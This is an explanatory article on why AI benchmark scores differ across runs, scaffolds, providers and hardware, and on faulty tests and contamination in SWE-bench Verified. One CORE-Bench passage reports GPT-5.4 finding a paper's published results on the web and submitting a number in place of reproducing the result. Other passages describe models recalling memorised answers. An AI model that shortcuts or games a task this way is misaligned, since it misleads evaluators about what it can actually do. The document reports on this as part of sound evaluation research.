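Runs still differed when the temperature was set to zero, even though the model should then always pick the most likely word. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware and software change a word now and then, and because an agent builds on everything it has already written, one changed word can affect the rest of the run. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its reasoning were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run went straight to a single file and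 put its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

Temperature zero can also change what the test measures. With that setting, DeepSWE-preview's average in the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against using temperature zero for another reason. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting one true-or-false question right and a 40% chance on another. At temperature zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the randomness between attempts but makes the tasks differ more from each other, and more runs can't reduce that part of the error. In Miller's own example, the variance between tasks triples.

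Rankings can still be useful even when scores change between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, ran eight agents on every task three times. The top agent's score ranged from 32.7% to 40.2%, but it came first in all three rounds, and the same agents came second and last each time. Only agents with similar scores swapped places. On a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, a 10-point gap is usually real, but one run of each model is usually not enough to confirm a 2-point gap.

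### Comparing two models task by task

The results often already contain some of that evidence. When two models attempt the same tasks, they share some of the luck in which tasks were chosen, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Comparing the models on each task, instead of comparing their totals, takes this into account.

Suppose model A solves 410 of 500 tasks and model B solves 400, so A leads by 2 points, 82% to 80%. If a reader treats the two scores as independent, the errors add up and the interval around the lead is about ±5 points. But suppose they had the same result on 450 tasks, either both solving the task or both failing. These tasks contribute nothing to the lead. It comes entirely from the other 50, of which A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 20. With *b* and *c* for these two numbers,

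*standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n*

which gives 1.4 points and an interval of ±2.8. A lead of 2 points is still within the range of chance, but the comparison is almost twice as sharp. If the 50 tasks had split 35 to 15, the lead would be 4 points. The task-by-task comparison would show that A is better, while the comparison of totals would still leave it open.

Miller recommends this paired method for every comparison where the models answered the same questions. It makes the comparison more precise without further testing, and the gain is larger when the models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used the formula above to compare models before and after extra training, on 100 questions at a time. The paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired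 ones.

To show how a table of scores can mislead, Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins two of three benchmarks by about 3 points each, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5 points. Only Galleon's win, on a test of 5,000 questions, is statistically significant. One of Dreadnought's wins came on a test of just 164 questions. The other came on a test of 2,500, but those were 250 problems translated into different languages.

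Pairing and repetition work well together because they reduce different errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that pairing can remove much of the error from the choice of tasks, while repetition reduces the error from each attempt. Miller calculates the effect of combining them on a 198-question test, assuming a moderate overlap between the questions that are hard for each model. With one answer per question, the smallest difference that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it is 7.5 points. Even if there were no randomness between attempts, detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 questions.

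A paired comparison needs each model's result on every task, so a reader who has only two percentages from two announcements can't do one. The wider interval is then safer to use.

### What an average hides

An average score can stay nearly the same across runs even when the results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same mid-range coding agent five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. The agent passed only 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time. It failed one every time and passed the other 16 in only some runs, so its results were inconsistent on half the scenarios.

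Imagine two agents that both score 60%, the first by always solving the same 60% of the tasks and the second by having a 60% chance on every task. The usual score, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, is known as *pass@1* and can't tell them apart. A stricter metric, *pass^k*, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of *k* attempts. Over eight attempts, the first agent still has a pass^8 of 60%. The second solves a given task eight times in a row with a probability of 0.6⁸, so its pass^8 is 1.7%. (The similar-looking *pass@k* counts a task if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. On pass@8 the first agent gets 60% and the second 99.9%.)

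Real agents fall somewhere in between. In the Stockholm experiment, DeepSWE-preview in the more elaborate scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. An agent with a 34.4% chance on every task would have a pass^5 of about 0.5%. So DeepSWE-preview solved some tasks quite reliably and many others in only some of its runs.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency over a much longer series, with every model attempting every task 20 times. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and works in a company's database. The grader then checks whether the database is in the right state, with no unwanted changes.

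| Model | Average score | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Tasks solved in some | Tasks solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra solved more than three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts. It resembles the first imaginary agent, and Kimi-K3 is closer to the second. (Li and colleagues report higher pass^20 figures for some models because their estimate gives some credit for a task solved, say, 18 times out of 20. For Kimi-K3 they report 17.6%, while the 68 tasks it solved every time make up 13.4% of the total.) Part of the variation comes from the simulated customer, another language model, which phrases its replies differently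 each time. Real customers do that too, so this variation seems reasonable to include.

Which of the two is better depends on whether somebody checks the work. Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, against 360 for Astra. If a person or a program can reliably recognise a correct result and request another attempt, Kimi-K3 will eventually complete more tasks. If the agent issues refunds on its own, a second attempt can't undo a wrong refund, so Astra's consistency matters more, particularly if its owner can find out which tasks it always fails and give those to someone else.

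A high pass^k also doesn't mean an agent will probably complete a long list of different tasks. Either of the imaginary agents has a 1.7% chance of solving eight different tasks picked at random, since even the first agent will almost certainly get one it can't do. The first agent's advantage appears only when the same task comes up repeatedly, as in customer service.

Researchers disagree about whether agents are becoming more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful attempts, so a task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1 and one it solves half the time scores 0. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers' broader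 measure of reliability, which also covers factors such as reworded instructions, improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose a lot. They acknowledge that two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow basis, and one benchmark had only 26 usable tasks.

The newest models in the Thinkingbox results are more consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks in all 20 attempts, and Opus 5 solved 241. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't among Rabanser and colleagues' 15 models, had a lower average than GPT-5.4 but solved 103 more tasks in all 20 attempts. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which had Astra operate a computer, found it similarly consistent: it solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and six in none. But *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that coding agents' pass@3 scores were two to three times their pass^3 scores, so the improvement may be limited to some models or kinds of work.

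Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are weaker evidence of reliability than they look. An agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. To be reasonably sure that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts at that task without a failure.

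## Why does the same model score differently in different setups?

Rerunning a test in the same setup can move a score by a few points, and changing the setup can move it much further. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four published scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports two, 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, adds 51.4% from an independent test and the 51.6% that Anthropic reported. With 731 tasks, chance alone would very rarely produce the 9.5-point gap between the lowest and highest scores.

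Every part of the setup, from the wording of the prompt to the computer's memory, can change a model's score.

### The prompt

GPQA Diamond has one of the simplest setups of any benchmark. The questions and options are fixed, so the tester only has to write the rest of the prompt and choose a temperature. Even so, Epoch AI found that four widely used programs for running it all use different prompts, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only two of the four prompts tell the model to think step by step.

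Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when nothing in the setup changed. A test this short could easily miss a prompt effect of two or three points, but prompt wording seems to be a minor concern for current reasoning models on multiple-choice questions.

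The setup matters more for agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the organisation's prompt for that benchmark, which tells the model not to change the project's tests. Without this instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function and update the tests to match. The grader would then run the original tests, which still use the old name, and mark a good fix as a failure.

### The scaffold

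Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had already reported a larger gap. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and each time this happened they failed the task.

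A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold it runs in. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, in which an agent gets the code and data of a published paper and has to reproduce one of its results. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 20 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark, and 37 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code. Anyone who tested both models only in CORE-Agent would have thought Opus was much better at this work, but with each model in its own developer's scaffold, GPT-5.4 solved one more task than Opus.

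In one of these tasks, CORE-Agent's links to the data were broken, so the input folder was empty. Opus 4.6 repaired the links and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, GPT-5.4 ran the paper's code, which crashed because a file path was too long. The model found the cause, changed one setting and finished. GPT-5.4 tried to read answers off images of charts in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but only 1% of its Codex runs. Across the models, reading a chart usually worked after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had stopped trying to run the code.

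A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and the same share with another scaffold, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Some of those differences are probably random, since each combination of model and scaffold ran only once.

### How much does the scaffold matter compared with the model?

Broader surveys have found smaller effects than these cases. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own scaffold. After they accounted for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. This ratio depends on their choice of models, which included GPT-5 nano, a very small model,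 as well as the strongest models from three companies. Two leading models will differ much less, so the choice of scaffold could easily matter as much as the choice between them.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks, running each model in three scaffolds. Inkling, the weakest of the three, scored between 84.1% and 91.6% depending on the scaffold, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but both models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so there was little room for a difference.

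METR measures time horizons in two general-purpose scaffolds, and people suspected that these held models back compared with commercial coding agents. METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither model's result differed significantly from its result in METR's usual scaffold. The commercial agents are designed for a user who checks in now and then, but METR's tests run without one. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, even though no user was present.

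On average, the choice of model affects a score more than the choice of scaffold, so the section heading "Scaffolds matter as much as models" in Brand and Denain's 2025 report now looks exaggerated as a general rule. But a bad match between a particular model and scaffold can still lower the score by dozens of points, and a reader who sees only one score can't tell whether this has happened.

The number of tasks doesn't help much here. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how far a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new scaffolds. In simplified notation, their formula is

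*reliability = M ÷ (M + T ÷ tasks + S ÷ scaffolds + E ÷ (tasks × scaffolds))*

*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, *S* is the variance from models being well or badly suited to particular scaffolds, and *E* is the variance from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with *T* and *E*, but only adding scaffolds shrinks the term with *S*. If *S* were as large as *M* and the tester used two scaffolds, reliability could not exceed 0.67, however many tasks the tester used.

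Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. An agent leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems reliably but still be a poor guide to which model is best.

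### The interface and the provider

A scaffold reaches the model through an interface, which can affect scores by limiting what each request contains. MiniMax (2025) reported this effect for the company's M2 model, which reasons in writing between actions. Many programs use an interface that has no place for this earlier reasoning, so at each step the model receives a record of its actions but not the reasons for them. On a version of tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it. The gap was 12.6 points on a web research test and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax was promoting its own interface at the time, but the explanation is plausible. A software agent can perhaps recover most of its plan from the code it has changed, while an agent in a long conversation has less information to work from.

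For open-weight models, the tester must also choose a provider, since many companies host the same model on their own servers. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score varied by provider, and most of the causes it identified were unrelated to the model's ability in science. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or stopped the model before their advertised limit. Amazon Bedrock did not receive gpt-oss's reasoning-effort setting, so the model did equally well at "low", "medium" and "high". These faults affected the newly released GLM-4.6 more than the older Qwen3.

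Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then counted the question as wrong, which it doesn't do in its regular evaluations. The experiment therefore shows what a hurried tester would measure, or what a customer would experience if their software stopped retrying after a few errors. A careful tester can remove many of these failures, but that takes time, and people want scores for a new model in its first week, when hosting is worst.

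Providers differ in less visible ways too. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the same version of gpt-oss and lists scores from 41.5% to 51.0% on the 2025 AIME problems. It attributes the gap to some services storing the model's numbers less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run, though the best and worst of 19 services would differ somewhat by chance anyway. A buyer can't tell from the model's name which precision a service uses.

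Even when testers run a model on their own machine, its score can depend on the software they use to run it. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared six such programs on five fairly small models, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. On GPQA Diamond, the best and worst programs were between 3.5 and 8.6 points apart, depending on the model. The largest gap, 16.6 points, was on GSM8K, where a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with one program and 61.9% with another. For three of the five models, however, the gap on GSM8K was under 0.4 points. Part of the variation came from different default settings, which a tester can correct, and part from the kind of rounding differences that make repeated runs diverge.

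These effects rarely changed the models' ranking, because most of the five had scores that were far apart. The ranking changed in one of 20 comparisons, between two models with close GPQA scores. Pape and colleagues also searched more than 35,000 machine learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which program they used.

### Memory and time

An agent that writes and runs software can score higher on a bigger computer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company discovered this while testing a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

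The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed the agent that amount but shut the task down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end an otherwise successful attempt. The official leaderboard ran on a system that followed the same specification but tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same model, harness and tasks in six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure failures fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended amounts and 0.5% without a limit.

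Scores didn't change significantly up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so avoiding crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra resources also let the agent solve tasks with methods that had been out of reach, such as installing large software libraries or running tests that need a lot of memory. The score rose by 6 points between the strictest setting and the most generous.

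In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual data science tools. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit they run out before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that write memory-efficient code, while a generous one favours models that make good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable to test, but the two scores measure somewhat different abilities.

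The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, and quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Staff also had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the setups are documented and matched.

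Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method. Its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more memory and processing power than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the results. They also gave every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Any change to an agent's resources now produces a new major version, and everyone has to run the test again, which is partly why the update is called 4.0 and not 3.1.

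A limit on time or reply length can still affect some models more than others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum reply length. It used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and the maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows it longer replies. But reaching a limit doesn't always lower a score much. In Dan and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the 50-minute limit on 78 of 642 tasks, but 65 of those still passed because the grader graded whatever repair was in place at the deadline. More time could have added at most 13 tasks, or 2 points.

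### What a failure can show

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. It matters because a success is stronger evidence of a model's ability than a failure is of its inability. An agent that reproduces a paper's result without cheating or guessing can do so in at least one setup, but an agent may fail because a tool is missing or a link to the data is broken.

A model that fails a task in one scaffold may solve it in another. GPT-5.4 failed 19 of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks in the CORE-Agent scaffold, but Nadgir and colleagues found that it had solved every one of the 39 in at least one scaffold. The model therefore had the ability to solve the tasks it failed. It still isn't a 100% reliable agent, since nobody knows in advance which scaffold will work for which task.

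A poor setup can also hide progress for months. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and re-tested important models. The same models scored significantly higher. When a score is too low, buyers may overlook a model that is good value, and safety testers may miss a danger.

Testers can't prove that a model is unable to do something, but a failure becomes better evidence of inability as they rule out other explanations. When METR suspected that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code needed more tokens, it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. Together with similar results in another scaffold, this is fairly good evidence that no obvious fault in the setup lowered METR's original estimate.

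### A common scaffold or the best one?

Testers can compare models by running them all in the same scaffold, but to find the limit of what each model can do, they should use the best scaffold available for it. These two approaches can rank the models differently, as they do in the SWE-Bench Pro results that CAIS collected.

| Model | CAIS's test in Terminus-2 | CAIS's test in Codex | Developer's reported score |
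|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by about 6 points in the common scaffold, but GPT-5.4 leads by about 4 points in the developers' own figures. The two models' best results in the table are one point apart, which is well within the range of chance.

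A common scaffold has the advantage that nobody has tuned it to make one model look good. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold sufficient for comparing models and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark. But although every model faces the same conditions in a common scaffold, some may be better prepared for those conditions than others. CAIS found that OpenAI's models consistently did better in Codex than in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. The difference was 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for the older GPT-5.

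Choosing the best scaffold causes a different bias. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard shows only the highest-scoring submission for each model, whichever scaffold it used. A popular model tried in ten scaffolds has ten chances of a lucky run or a good match, while an obscure one may have only one. The best score is useful for estimating what a model can do, but it biases comparisons in favor of models that have been tried in more scaffolds.

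Many buyers need to know how models perform in the setup they will use, rather than either kind of score. For example, a company that has already chosen OpenCode for its programmers needs to know how the models perform in OpenCode.

### Cost and effort

Many models have a setting for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much they write to themselves before answering or acting. More effort costs more and doesn't reliably help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found that accuracy was equal or worse at higher effort in 21 of them. Some of those differences must be due to chance, since several of the benchmarks had 50 tasks or fewer. "High" effort for the Claude models also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is small for a long task. The result is good evidence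 that more effort doesn't always help, but weak evidence about how much today's models gain from it.

On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 92.3% at low effort, 94.9% at medium and 97.4% at both high and extra high. Each increase came from solving one more task. Nadgir and colleagues also got 97.4% from GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort, for roughly 60% less money than GPT-5.4 at high effort.

A score reported without its cost can leave out most of what a buyer would want to know. On a benchmark of web browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to test GPT-5 in one scaffold and $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and the scores were only 2 points apart. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so the price difference can't be attributed to either one alone. In the same study, Claude models did better in the more expensive scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in the cheaper one,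 so moving Claude Sonnet 4 to the cheaper scaffold to save money would probably have lowered its score.

Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and draw a *Pareto frontier* through the systems that give the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by far the cheapest of the models whose prices they quote, was on it in seven. It usually wasn't the most accurate, but no other system matched its accuracy for the same money. Cost rankings can go out of date faster than scores because prices change. OpenAI, for example, cut o3's price by 80% after its release.

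A scaffold can change the cost of running a model even when it hardly changes the score. In the test by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, but its scores differed by only 1.5 points.

Cost also limits how well outsiders can test a model. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web browsing benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000. The model's developer could afford those runs more easily, and could also repeat the test in several scaffolds and publish the best result.

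### Do developers inflate their scores?

A developer could raise a score considerably through the many choices in the setup, without faking anything. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models from eight companies. GPT-5 scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek R1 scored 71.5% according to DeepSeek and 71.7% according to Epoch AI. Published scores exceeded Epoch AI's by at most 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None of the differences was statistically significant.

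This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out slight exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so its test would have missed an exaggeration of less than about 4 to 6 points. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves, and the eighth, for a Mistral model, came from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Six of the developers' seven scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and on average they were 1.1 points higher, which could be chance. The comparison also covers only one model per company and one benchmark with an unusually simple setup. It doesn't include the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Epoch AI scored 10 points lower than Anthropic did.

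Scores on agent benchmarks can differ more between setups, and developers have sometimes left out tasks that didn't run on their systems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI uses 484 and calculated that leaving out the other 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points. The most a model could gain from the omission is 3.2 points, if it solved the other 484 tasks and failed all 16.

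The scaffold accounts for much larger gaps. OpenAI's reported SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.4 nano is 15 points higher than the score CAIS measured in the Terminus-2 scaffold. When CAIS switched to Codex, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. For GPT-5.4 mini it shrank from 16.1 points to 3.7, and for GPT-5.4 from 7.2 to 3. The remaining 3 or 4 points could be chance or some detail of the setup that OpenAI didn't publish. For Opus 4.6, however, CAIS's score in a plain scaffold was 3.3 points higher than the one Anthropic reported.

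## What if the test is faulty or the model has seen the answers?

Even with a good setup and ten repeated runs, a score can mislead if the grader rejects correct answers or the model saw the answers in training. SWE-bench Verified turned out to have both problems, although three engineers had checked each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. For the next year and a half, developers of coding models routinely quoted their scores on it. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

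### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or human.

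The most common fault was a *narrow* test, which requires some detail of the original fix that the task description never mentions. OpenAI found such tests in 35.5% of the tasks it audited. For example, pylint checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests import that function by name. If a model fixes the diagrams correctly but gives its function a different name, the tests fail with an import error and the model gets no credit.

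A *wide* test checks for behaviour that the description doesn't mention, and 18.8% of the audited tasks had one. In a task from SymPy, an algebra library, the description mentions only one bug, which makes a function for solving equations with remainders miss the solution zero. The original fix dealt with this bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the tasks had various other faults.

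SWE-bench is prone to such faults because the programmers who wrote its tests wanted to confirm that one particular change worked. They had no reason to make the tests fair to other solutions.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, 82 of which were broken. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3, a good model, struggled with them, so they were more likely to include impossible ones. The 82 broken tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are broken, and the share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The tests for those 362 must accept at least some solutions, because o3 passed them consistently, but some could be too lenient.

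If no model could solve any of the 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be

*(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%*

The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it could gain at most about 13 more tasks. If this reading is right, the slowdown was very weak evidence of whether models were still improving.

Two months later, Claude Opus 4.7 passed that ceiling. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figure as 87.6%, or about 438 tasks, which must include at least 20 of the 82. The model may have remembered the answers, but the score doesn't prove that it did. The reviewers considered some of the tasks extremely difficult rather than impossible, and a strong model can sometimes guess from the surrounding code what a test will require.

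### What the models remembered

SWE-bench is highly vulnerable to contamination because its bug reports, fixes and tests all come from popular public projects, and AI developers train their models on public code.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct recollection that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. On an ordinary task, a pass doesn't show whether the model worked out the fix or remembered it. Skill alone was not supposed to be enough for these 31 tasks, so the passes suggested that the model had another source of information.

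The company then built an automated system in which GPT-5 questioned three models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task description, the original fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details about the task and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

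All three models had seen at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix, including the exact condition it added, from a fragment of one description. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the corrected line of code from just a task's ID number.

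The probe can't show how many points contamination added. It shows that a model can produce the answer after up to 15 attempts to extract it, but the model may not use that answer when it sees only a bug report and a few thousand files. The probe also can't show that the model would have failed if it hadn't seen the answer. Some of the fixes it recalled, such as skipping a database query when the username is empty, are simple enough that a good model would probably find them anyway. OpenAI concluded that rising scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real-world software development. The evidence for contamination is strong, but that conclusion goes further than the probe can support.

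### How many points does contamination add?

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separates whether a model saw a test from how much that changed its score. Measuring the change requires knowing how the same model would have scored without seeing the test, which outsiders never find out for a commercial model. Researchers can make this comparison themselves with small models.

In one such experiment, described in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. That is a large gain from contamination, but a third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples without the benchmarks, scored 8 points higher than the contaminated one.

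For a cleaner test, Singh made up tasks that no amount of skill could solve. The model had to choose one of four values, and a private list that it could not deduce determined which was correct. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared how the two copies did on the same task. On tasks whose answers they had not seen, the models got about 25%, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answers added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the kind of task, and most of the gain usually remained when Singh reworded the questions. Because the gain varies this much, nobody can correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard number of points.

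For SWE-bench Verified itself, the closest thing to an estimate comes from disguising the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) renamed the files, functions and variables in each project, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the code, rewrote parts of it and reworded the bug reports. The bug remained, and the same tests were used to check whether the model had fixed it.

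| Model | Score on the original code | Score on the disguised code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

(The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is probably larger than it would have been on all 500.)

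The new names caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the bug report had little effect. The two models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely spent more than 80% of their extra steps finding the right place in the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same fix both times. So part of what the models had learned was how to find their way around these projects, which is different from remembering the answers. Whether that knowledge should count depends on the user. It helps someone who maintains a Django website, but not a bank with its own private code.

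Misleading names might slow down even a programmer who had never seen the project. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's score stayed at 17.3%. This is some evidence that the names alone don't lower scores, but the model solved only 19 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on the old tasks would have meant four or five fewer solved tasks, and chance could hide a drop of that size. The 6 to 14 points are therefore best read as a rough upper estimate of what familiarity contributed.

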